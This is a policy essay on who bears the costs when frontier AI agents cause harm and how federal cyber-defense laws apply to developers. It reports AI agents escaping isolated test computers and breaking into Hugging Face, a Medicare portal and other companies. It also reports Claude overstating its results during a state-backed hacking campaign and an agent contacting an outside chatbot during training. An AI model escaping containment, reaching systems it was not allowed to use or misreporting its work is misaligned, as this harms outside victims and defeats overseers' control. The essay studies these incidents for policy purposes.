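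OpenAI took longer to disclose a case in Australia than the one at Hugging Face. On September 10, it told the Australian government that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. This was twelve weeks after the access and about two weeks after OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face. When it published that report, OpenAI either had not found the Australian case or had not yet told the government about it. California has since alleged that OpenAI's agents gained access to government databases containing confidential medical information, according to *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI из-за атаки ИИ-агентов на Hugging Face* (2026). The allegation may refer to the same incident.

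The table compares the three better-documented cases.

| Developer and date of access | Victims | Who noticed first | Delay before disclosure | Known cost or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hugging Face and a Modal customer | Hugging Face | Five days by Hugging Face, ten by OpenAI | Repairs and investigation; lawsuits pending |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Three outside companies | Anthropic, in a later review | Up to about three months | No penalty known |
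| OpenAI, June 18, 2026 | Australia's Medicare portal | Apparently OpenAI | Twelve weeks | No penalty known |

The fastest disclosure came from the one victim known to have caught the intruder on its own. In the other two cases, the public and probably the victims depended on the developer to look for the problem and report it. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why a short list of known incidents is weak evidence that few have occurred.

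### How many incidents are there?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide details of all the incidents. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made only 27 public. The state lists alleged incidents involving Hugging Face, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia), and RubyGems (a repository of shared software).

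These claims are unproven, and the 80 losses of control should not be counted as 80 successful attacks. An agent can escape control in some sense by opening a forbidden website without hurting anybody. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of troubling behavior by agents, but counts also depend on how thoroughly a company searches its records. A developer that searches thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't, so comparing companies by their published incidents could punish the more careful one.

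Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the developers. OpenAI's account is better supported than most because the security company CrowdStrike helped check it, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of how the models behaved. Hugging Face also reconstructed the attack from its own records. The accounts of the Anthropic cases rely more on Anthropic's own review.

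There is some evidence that OpenAI's detection improved after July. On September 20, another agent allegedly got out of its isolated computer during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, according to California, whereas in July it had taken days. But the training run continued for two more hours before people stepped in.

### What the developer may have to pay

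Fifteen state attorneys general warned OpenAI in August to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, filed the first lawsuit over the breach on September 29. The group makes the economists' argument in legal terms, accusing OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". It says responding to the incident took time and resources away from its other work, and it wants a court order against further unauthorized access. OpenAI called the case meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

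Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. He accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is an activity that endangers or harms the public. The state seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, far too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size, but a different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its tests, which could cost the company much more than the fines.

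No court has yet ruled on either claim, so it is too early to say how much of the liability for such harm developers will bear. But the cases show that a developer can face legal consequences even when its immediate victim decides not to sue.

### Attackers who use the models

Harm from misuse was publicly known before these testing accidents. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making only a few important decisions. After detecting the campaign in mid-September, the company closed the accounts and notified the affected organizations.

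This case supports the argument in that the victims' losses came partly from a product that Anthropic built, ran on its own computers and sold to the attackers. Surnow notes that Anthropic suffered no repercussions for it. But the attackers had chosen to commit a crime, and Anthropic caught them, which it could do because it hosted and monitored the model they were using.

The evidence is also limited because Anthropic was the main source for what happened and didn't name the victims. It reported that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results or claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, so even the estimate of 80 to 90 percent is a better measure of the labor the attackers saved than of the damage they did. Other governments' hackers have gained from AI too. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that a North Korean group had used AI to build a stock of attack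 tools too large to manage easily without it. This is evidence of greater capability, but the losses it has caused are unknown.

How much harm the developer caused depends on what the attackers would have done without its model. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* (2026), by the former CISA official David Mussington, argues that much of the relevant skill no longer depends on the most advanced models. He cites a research project that used a mid-range open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, all of which Google confirmed. If attackers can easily switch to such a model, a frontier developer that refuses to serve them prevents less harm than it appears to.

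Mussington's point makes any single developer less important but does not remove the hazard. A company that publishes a capable open model also creates a danger to others, and it can't close an attacker's account afterward. Substitutes may also be weaker. Mussington describes a test on the Firefox browser in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times, compared with twice for the previous generation of model. The developer's decision about whom to serve still matters a lot for attackers who need the strongest model.

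### Who pays for the fixes?

Federal officials also asked banks to take precautions because of Mythos Preview, a model another company had built, before anyone was known to have attacked them with it. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting to make sure they were preparing for the risks from Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

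Large technology companies using Anthropic's Mythos model discovered more than 10,000 security flaws within a month of its release, five to ten times their earlier rate, according to an Anthropic report cited by Surnow. Some were decades old, according to Mussington. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. Representative Andy Ogles told a House hearing that the company gave roughly 50 large organizations early access so they could find and repair flaws before attackers did, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

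Each discovery creates work for other people. The software's maker has to write a patch to fix the flaw, and every organization that runs the software then has to test and install it. Surnow expects small and foreign companies to suffer the heaviest losses because they have less money for security and less access to the best models. Delay has become riskier for all of them because, by her figures, the typical time between when a flaw is published and when it is used in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026.

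It would be unfair to hold AI developers responsible for all of this repair work. They found flaws in software they did not write, and the vendors that sold it are partly responsible. The repairs also have lasting value, since attackers can't use a flaw once it is fixed.

A software flaw that nobody would have found might never have harmed anyone. AI has made such flaws easier to find, and the hurry to fix them comes largely from fear that attackers have similar models or soon will. Although the vendor is responsible for the defect, AI developers are therefore responsible for some of the urgency. Nobody appears to have worked out how to divide the cost between them, but a developer that finds flaws and reports them privately surely deserves a smaller share than one that releases an equally capable model to everyone.

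Even a developer's precautions can hinder defenders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been running with reduced safeguards, but the company faced the full set when it tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. Their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The company explicitly said that this was not an argument against safeguards, and OpenAI later gave it access to models with fewer restrictions.

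### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

Failures in mid-November 2026 suggested that the rush to fix flaws might itself be causing damage. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide on November 13 after a system failed. Airlines canceled more than 20,000 flights. Microsoft's email service broke down, customers of JPMorgan Chase and other banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and part of the National Security Agency's network had problems.

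The strongest claim about the cause of the outages comes from a closed briefing, where bank executives and NSA officials reportedly told members of Congress that attempts to repair flaws found by AI had caused them. The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости* summarizes the Washington Sun's report on the briefing, which relied on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. One congressional source said that organizations were trying to install more patches at once than their systems could handle. Boguslaw's *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (2026) also links the outages to hasty patches but cites the same report, so it does not confirm the claim independently.

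In public, JPMorgan blamed software errors, the NSA cited planned maintenance and Microsoft cited a technical defect (*Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев*, 2026). A patch could have led to any of these, but none of the three organizations said so. Jonathan Gould, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, called JPMorgan's outage "an isolated incident" (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*, 2026).

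Public testimony was also more cautious than the private briefing. At a House Homeland Security Committee hearing on November 18, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said there was no indication that the outages were related. Fox 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages* reports that officials had traced the FAA's failure to a router installation in Arkansas but did not know exactly what went wrong. This weakens the case for blaming AI for the FAA's failure, since nobody has publicly shown that the installation was connected to a flaw that AI found.

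But Clayton's statement doesn't rule out the explanation given in private. Several organizations could break their own systems in the same week by patching too quickly, without sharing any fault or attacker. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption", according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Fox 5 that companies were deploying fixes too quickly and breaking their systems. Neither offered evidence about a particular outage. Banks and agencies may also prefer to blame a flood of AI discoveries rather than their own testing.

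The surge in software flaws is better documented. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly twenty times as many as in November 2025, according to the security company Qualys. One security executive told Reuters that emergency patches now go into essential systems within hours, often without full testing. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted about 100,000 publicly disclosed in 2026. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent. Organizations that can identify these early could avoid much of the rushed patching, while others must choose between risking an attack and risking breaking their own systems.

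AI-driven patching could therefore plausibly have contributed to some of the November outages, probably more so at the banks than in aviation, but the public evidence doesn't establish this for any of them. Even if patching was the cause, the developer, the software's original maker and the operator that skipped its tests would all have contributed to the damage.

### The December hearing

On December 2, 2026, two House Oversight subcommittees held a hearing on the hacks by AI agents. The committee's record, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), lists it as regular business, but Democrats used it to preview their plans for January, when they expected to have more power after the midterm elections. They promised investigations and new rules for AI companies. Toh's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) had already called for an examination of systemic failures that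 could lead to regulation.

Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, argued that companies whose models are capable of such breaches must secure the systems they run, and can't excuse themselves by calling the models too powerful or unpredictable to control. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for mandatory guardrails in place of self-regulation. The group also wants government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, so at least one leading supporter of designation does not think protection is enough.

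Republicans and industry groups mostly wanted to use existing laws first. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri pointed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But as Johnson explains, criminal liability under that law requires a specific intent to access a computer without authorization, and in many of the reported cases no person had asked the agent to break in. The law was written for human intruders, and a developer can carelessly cause a breach without committing a crime under it.

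Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, also preferred existing laws to new ones, but he placed responsibility with the developers. He objected to calling the agents "rogue", because people had designed the isolated environments, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the tests. In his view, the law can require them to take reasonable care and hold them responsible when they don't. Chilson and METR also noted that developers had deliberately lowered some safeguards for the tests. A developer can have good reason to do this, since it needs to know what a model can do without them. But the developer decides to take the risk, and companies like Hugging Face have no say.

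## What do the tools of cooperative defense do when the company is the source?

A frontier developer whose agents break into another company could receive much the same federal help as that company. The government offers private meetings with officials, free security services and legal protection for sharing information, and it is about to require incident reports. All of these tools are designed for a company that someone has attacked. When the company's own models are the danger, some of the tools are still useful, but others may mainly keep facts from the people those models harmed.

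### Protected sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" (technical details of attacks and weaknesses) and "defensive measures" with one another and with government. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists protections against antitrust claims, certain other lawsuits and public disclosure. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) adds that the Act limits how regulators use the information. These provisions have different effects when the company that shares the information also caused the incident.

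| Provision | What it protects | Effect when the company caused the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Monitoring one's own systems, and sharing or receiving threat information | The victim can still sue over the break-in |
| Antitrust | Exchanges of threat information between private companies, including rivals | Developers can warn each other, but probably can't agree to slow down |
| Disclosure | Shared information stays out of reach of freedom-of-information requests, and the company keeps its privilege and trade secret claims | The public, and perhaps the victim, may never see the report |
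| Regulatory use | Agencies may not use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities | The company may be able to keep its own report out of an enforcement case |

The Act's liability protection covers only lawsuits over the monitoring or the sharing, such as one by a customer whose personal details appeared in a threat warning. Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in, whatever OpenAI had told the government. The Act therefore leaves roughly unchanged the share of the harm that a developer bears, which is the crucial number in the earlier model.

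The limit on regulators is more troubling. Agencies may draw on shared indicators when they write cybersecurity rules, but they may not use them to act against a company's lawful activities. It is unclear whether an accidental break-in by an AI agent counts as lawful. The main federal hacking law requires intent, so a developer could argue that a careless test broke no law and that the agency therefore cannot use its report against it. An agency could reply that the test violated some other law, such as the nuisance law California relies on. The agency could presumably also use the same facts if it learned them from the victim.

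All of this applies only if a developer's report about its own model counts as a cyber threat indicator. The Act's definition covers information needed to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. It does not require the company sharing the information to be the victim. OpenAI's account of which flaws its agents exploited at Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify, since defenders can use those details no matter who ran the agents. The Act also treats weaknesses in a company's procedures as vulnerabilities if they could help someone defeat a security control, so a developer might claim protection for a description of its own careless testing.

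Other reports would probably fall outside the definition. A test showing that a model is generally good at finding software flaws does not identify any particular flaw or attack. A report that a model gave useful advice on making a pathogen does not concern computer security. The Act thus protects details of a past cyberattack better than it protects early warnings about what a new model can do.

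Congress could fix this by protecting such early warnings but letting regulators act on a report when the reporting company's own system did the damage. It could also require officials to tell the victim. Congress has had several chances to amend the Act because it keeps expiring. The original version expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored it in November. It lapsed again briefly in early 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), the latest extension runs to December 11, 2026.

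The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but a July vote to begin Senate debate on it failed. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who wants the law to address free speech concerns, as the main obstacle to a long extension. The public dispute has mostly been about free speech and the length of the extension. How the law treats companies that report on their own dangerous products does not seem to have been a prominent issue.

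### Meetings in private

Like the partnership council it replaced, ANCHOR-CI is exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires the government to meet outside advisers in public. According to CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, by a former CISA employee, the exemption lets officials and companies meet without public notice, skip the usual public records, and choose members for their expertise instead of balancing interests. Freedom-of-information law still applies to the records they do keep.

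Victims have a strong case for privacy. A water utility can't describe an unrepaired flaw in its pumps at a public meeting without telling attackers about it. The secretary of homeland security cited the "sensitive nature of the subject matter" to justify the new exemption, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

The councils form recommendations as well as exchange warnings, so a developer might use the same meeting to discuss how closely the government should supervise its tests. People whom a failed test could hurt have an interest in those recommendations but would not necessarily have a seat. The department wants each council to represent a cross-section of its community, including companies of different sizes and from different places, but a council could meet that goal with only AI developers as members.

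*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, warns that a public body that keeps revising its own standards is open to influence from whoever before it has the most technical skill, which with frontier AI will usually be the developers. Khan notes that the ordinary process for making binding rules, with public comment and stated reasons, offers some protection. Private advice is less worrying if it feeds into that process than if it replaces it.

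ANCHOR-CI gives companies less control than before. Industries used to choose their own representatives, but the director of CISA now approves or removes council members. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, a former CISA official worries that this could make the councils less independent and less candid. For someone who fears self-regulation, the change is an improvement, although its value depends on how willing the director is to disappoint the industry.

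According to the same article, the notice creating ANCHOR-CI left out the old charter's ethics rules, membership lists and recordkeeping requirements, which will probably appear in later bylaws. Those bylaws could fix most of the problem with little downside. CISA could publish members' names, meeting subjects and any policy recommendations, and keep only the technical details secret. It could also invite hospitals and software maintainers to any council that discusses frontier models.

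It is unclear whether the new scheme protects companies as well as the old one did. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks its predecessor's liability protections, and quotes officials of the health and water information-sharing centers who regret this. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) says the legal protections survived. The exemption from the open-meetings law clearly survived, but it does not by itself shield companies from lawsuits.

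AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and security, says ANCHOR-CI's members may come from emerging industries, which could include AI. Matt Hayden told CyberScoop that the director can add single companies to existing sectors, but other accounts mention only the power to appoint companies to councils. An appointment would bring a developer into the meetings but would not necessarily give it the legal status or priority of critical infrastructure.

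### Who has to report an attack?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will make some voluntary sharing mandatory. Under the proposed rule, covered companies must tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA will be able to issue subpoenas, and companies would have to keep incident records for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

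CIRCIA defines a reportable incident as one "experienced by" the covered company. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) similarly says the duty to report begins when a company experiences an incident that jeopardizes an information system or the information on it. In the proposed rule's list of serious incidents, "third-party compromise" means an intruder reaching the company through one of its suppliers, not the company's software breaking into someone else's systems.

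This fits the law's purpose. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) says the reports are meant to help CISA assist victims quickly, spot trends and warn other defenders. When the attacker is a criminal, it makes sense for the victim to report, because the attacker won't. But an AI developer is a known company with good records of what its agents did, and it may know about a break-in long before the victim does.

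The table applies the definition to the incidents of 2026, as if the rule had already been in force and had covered the developers.

| Incident | Effect on the developer's own systems | Would the developer have had to report? | Would the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Agents escaped isolated computers and knocked out an internal service | Possibly, but only for the effect on its own systems | Probably, if large enough for the rule to cover |
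| Anthropic's models enter three companies | Apparently none, because a vendor had given the models internet access | Probably not | Depends on each company's size and sector |
| OpenAI's agents access Australia's Medicare portal | Unclear | Probably not for the access itself | No, because it belongs to a foreign government |

The law would work best in the Hugging Face case, where the victim caught the intruder and spoke up anyway, and would help least where the public depended on the developer.

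Extending the reporting duty to incidents that a company's systems cause would close the largest gap, but the deadline would still start only when the company believes something has happened. A company that hasn't looked would have no deadline to meet, and Anthropic had not looked until it reviewed its old tests. A better rule would also require developers to search their test records regularly and to notify the victim as well as CISA.

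CIRCIA generally bars governments from regulating or punishing a company on the basis of information they obtained only through that company's report. This makes sense for a hospital whose patient records have just been stolen. If Congress required developers to report hazards they create but left this provision unchanged, officials could learn of a dangerous practice and then struggle to act on it.

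None of this is in force yet. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and two later targets, then sent a final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still there on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. The rule's final wording is not public, so CISA may have changed the details, but it can't easily drop "experienced by" because Congress wrote those words.

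CISA also updated its voluntary reporting form in November. According to MeriTalk, its questions include ones about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques, insider threats and what the "adversary" did. A developer could use such a form to report its own agent, but the questions seem written for cases where the attacker is someone else.

A broader duty would need careful definitions. Khan notes that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition four years after CIRCIA passed, and expects OpenAI's proposed term "critical safety incident" to cause similar trouble. A rule that treated every escape from control alike would give officials too many trivial reports. State laws on frontier AI already contain some definitions that Congress could borrow.

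### When free help replaces private spending

Free government help replaces private spending when it does a job the company would otherwise have paid for. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million on security, and CISA gives it scans worth $2 million. If that budget already covered all the security the company wanted, it can cut its spending to $8 million and be as safe as before. A small water utility that could not have afforded the scans gains protection from them.

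Security firms can't sell some kinds of help, such as warnings based on the secrets of American spy agencies, so these warnings add to the security a developer would have bought itself. They may even lead the developer to spend more, because learning of a foreign plan to steal its model weights gives it a new reason to protect them. That protection also benefits the public, since thieves could misuse the model.

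The government has rarely tracked the results of federal services, so it is hard to tell how often they have only saved companies money. Frontier developers can afford their own scans, so free federal scans probably replace some private spending. But the savings are so small compared with the cost of training a model that they are unlikely to make a developer much more or less careful.

Helping frontier developers also leaves less help for other operators. CyberScoop points out that designation affects how departments divide their limited resources, and CISA has had fewer people to spare since it lost staff. An adviser who spends a week with a frontier developer can't spend that week with a rural hospital, which needs the help more and endangers fewer people.

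Most of these services would not help when a customer misuses a model or an agent escapes during a test. The government could charge developers for routine services and concentrate its free help on dangers to outsiders. For example, its experts could try to break out of a developer's isolated test computers before the developer puts a dangerous model inside, if the developer agrees to fix any weaknesses they find. Some developers already accept voluntary testing of what their models can do, and this would also test how the company contains them.

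### A sharing center for AI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI, similar to those that serve banks and water utilities. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the White House's cyber director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models under agreements with developers. The center would share information about threats to AI security across the critical infrastructure sectors. As of late 2026, it was unclear whether the center had begun work.

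Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI has discovered, does part of the work of cooperative defense. The White House launched it in July 2026 under a June executive order, and the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the clearinghouse collects reports of flaws, checks them and removes duplicates, then passes them to the software's makers through a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. An official told Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first.

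Gold Eagle shows that cooperation can reduce a harm that developers helped create. More capable models have left other organizations with many flaws to repair, and a clearinghouse reduces that work by keeping two teams from working on the same flaw. It could also reduce the rushed patching that may have contributed to the November outages, if it tells operators which repairs can wait. These benefits go largely to outsiders, unlike those of free scans for a developer.

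But participants report flaws in software, much of it written by others. The clearinghouse does not appear to collect accounts of models that escaped from tests or helped criminals. A developer can therefore participate fully without disclosing its own worst incidents. The White House also declined to tell Gold which companies take part, so it is hard for outsiders to see who is contributing.

An AI sharing center could fill this gap if its members had to report failures of their own models. Other members could use these reports immediately. Several developers' models reached outside companies during tests run by contractors, and a prompt warning from one developer might have led the others to check theirs. Sharing the methods criminals use to get around a model's safeguards would also help every developer block them. The center would need members from outside the industry too, since software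 maintainers and hospitals have more reason than a rival developer to ask awkward questions.

CISA would be the obvious agency to connect such a center with infrastructure operators, but its role is uncertain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussion of a new federal group on AI risks has left out CISA. Experts told Geller that the group could have trouble working with operators without CISA.

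In a July letter quoted by Federal News Network, industry groups warned that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" if the 2015 Act lapsed. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because companies have long cited fear of lawsuits as a reason for withholding information.

### Immunity in exchange for candor

Defenders of legal protection argue that companies hide what others can use against them. A developer that expects every report to end up in a lawsuit will write fewer reports, and its lawyers may advise it not to investigate too closely. The public then loses the information without gaining any safety. On this view, immunity is worth granting because a government needs to hear about accidents to prevent similar ones.

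Evidence from older sectors shows that companies respond to legal risk. After the department abolished the old partnership council in 2025, the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until legal protections returned, according to FDD. Representatives of several other sectors also said they had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects. However, an industry that wants its protections back also has a motive to make the loss visible.

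Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the 2015 Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The companies and the FBI worked together to contain the intruders and shared what they learned with 80 other countries. The law firm, whose clients include companies that benefit from the Act, doesn't show how much the Act increased this sharing. The telephone companies were also victims, and a company has more to fear from reporting its own mistake than from reporting an attack on it. An AI developer may therefore need stronger protection before it will disclose its mistakes, but the public also has more reason to refuse that protection.

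Aviation has managed to get reports of this more embarrassing kind. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created a confidential reporting program. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses.

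Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send NASA reports of things that went wrong. NASA removes the names and other identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can usually avoid the fine or suspension, though the violation stays on record.

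This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot the FAA has found in violation within the past five years can't use it to escape a penalty. Airlines also have to notify a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, immediately after an accident, and its investigators publish their findings. Families of people killed in a crash can still sue the airline.

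The FAA also has a program for companies, which is a closer match for AI developers. An airline that accidentally breaks a safety rule can avoid a civil fine if it reports the violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a fix that the FAA accepts. The FAA then checks that the fix worked. The agency therefore judges whether the fix is good enough, whereas a company that receives a defensive tool makes that judgment itself.

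Aviation therefore gives up some punishment to learn about near misses, but still allows victims to be compensated. A similar rule for AI would treat the early warning signs at OpenAI differently from the break-in that followed. In May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission, with no known harm to outsiders. Under such a rule, an employee could have reported this in confidence to an independent body, which might have warned other developers and perhaps also OpenAI's own leaders. The July break-in would count as an accident, requiring a report and an outside investigation, and OpenAI would have no protection from the victim's claims.

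OpenAI does not seem to be asking for complete immunity either. Khan reports that its proposals include liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbor, though they state this as a single principle and leave the details to Congress. Khan also suggests a way to protect trade secrets without hiding problems from the government. A developer would publish a redacted report and file the full version confidentially with a regulator, which could check what had been removed.

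Some features of aviation's incident reporting would be hard to reproduce in AI. Pilots travel in the planes they fly, so they want other people to learn from their mistakes, whereas a developer's engineers rarely suffer when an agent breaks into somebody else's network. Removing names from reports also protects a pilot much better than it would protect a developer. There are many pilots, but Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so rivals could often guess which one had filed a report.

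The FAA's promise to waive penalties is also valuable because the agency can otherwise fine an airline or ground a pilot. Federal law gives officials few comparable penalties to waive for a frontier developer, so the main protection they could offer is immunity from lawsuits by victims. Aviation does not offer that immunity, and it is the protection most likely to make a developer less careful.

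## Are frontier developers also victims and defenders?

Frontier developers have a weak claim to protection from the people their models harm, but a much stronger claim to protection from thieves and saboteurs. Foreign governments have reasons to steal their models or destroy the data centers that run them. Other organizations use those models to find and fix flaws in their own software. The best argument against treating developers only as sources of hazard is that the public would be less safe if nobody helped protect developers.

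### What a thief could do with a model

Developing a frontier model can cost billions of dollars, but a thief who copies its weights gets the model without paying to develop it. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 study by the research organization RAND that identified 38 distinct ways to steal a developer's model weights. RAND also found that building data centers and hardware secure enough to stop the most sophisticated attackers would require sector-wide research that is still underdeveloped. No single company has much reason to pay for research that would protect its rivals equally well.

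Preventing the theft of a model's weights also protects people outside the company. When the Chinese group used Claude to attack about thirty organizations in 2025, Anthropic could see what it was doing and close its accounts. A group that had stolen the weights could run the model on its own computers, where Anthropic couldn't monitor it or shut it off, and could retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

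The best answer to the argument that developers are sources of hazard is that government help reduces the hazard directly. A warning from an intelligence agency about a planned theft makes the public safer even if it doesn't improve the developer's incentives.

But the developer's losses from a theft may differ greatly from the public's. If a rival company copies a model and sells it at half the price, the developer loses customers, while the public may benefit from the cheaper service. If a criminal gang copies the same model to hack hospitals, the developer may lose no customers, since it still has its own copy. A developer that looks only at its own losses will worry too much about the rival and too little about the gang.

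Requiring developers to spend on security could correct this. With the earlier model's invented numbers, requiring the firm with s = 0.2 to spend $22 million would cut the risk of theft from 5 percent to about 1.1 percent. Government warnings could then make that spending more effective. The danger of theft is thus a good reason both to help developers and to regulate their security.

An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without breaking in, by sending it large numbers of questions through the developer's ordinary service and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models and told federal agencies to work with companies on sharing information and reducing the problem. The administration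 officially regards developers as victims of distillation, at least.

It is less clear that distillation endangers anyone else. A distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards, and the original developer can't monitor how people use it. But the copy may be less capable, and much of the developer's loss is commercial. Federal help against distillation might therefore mainly protect revenue and the American lead in AI. Developers can also do a lot to limit distillation themselves, because it happens through a service they sell, and they decide who may use that service and how heavily.

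### Drones, outages and a bad update

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran attacked two Amazon data centers in the Middle East with drones. Mark Montgomery of the think tank FDD described the attacks to a House subcommittee the following month, at a hearing where Visner (2026) also testified. One attack caused little disruption. The other left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transportation, food delivery and financial services.

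Accidents can have similar effects. In October 2025, a faulty configuration at Amazon interrupted payment apps, banks, airlines and telephone companies, and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) uses the phrase "continuity of compute" for keeping AI data centers running through attacks and accidental failures, and describes it as critically important to the country.

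These cases fit the statutory definition of critical infrastructure well, because the harm comes from losing a service. They are a much weaker reply to the argument about hazard, because a data center that survives a drone attack keeps running for all its customers, including one who is using it to break into a bank. The losses in Dubai also came from ordinary cloud services failing, so they are better evidence for protecting cloud companies than for protecting frontier developers.

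Tampering with AI products is closer to weight theft, because it harms both the company and the public. In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. Amazon was the victim, but its customers would have suffered most of the damage. Better security at Amazon would have protected both the company and its customers.

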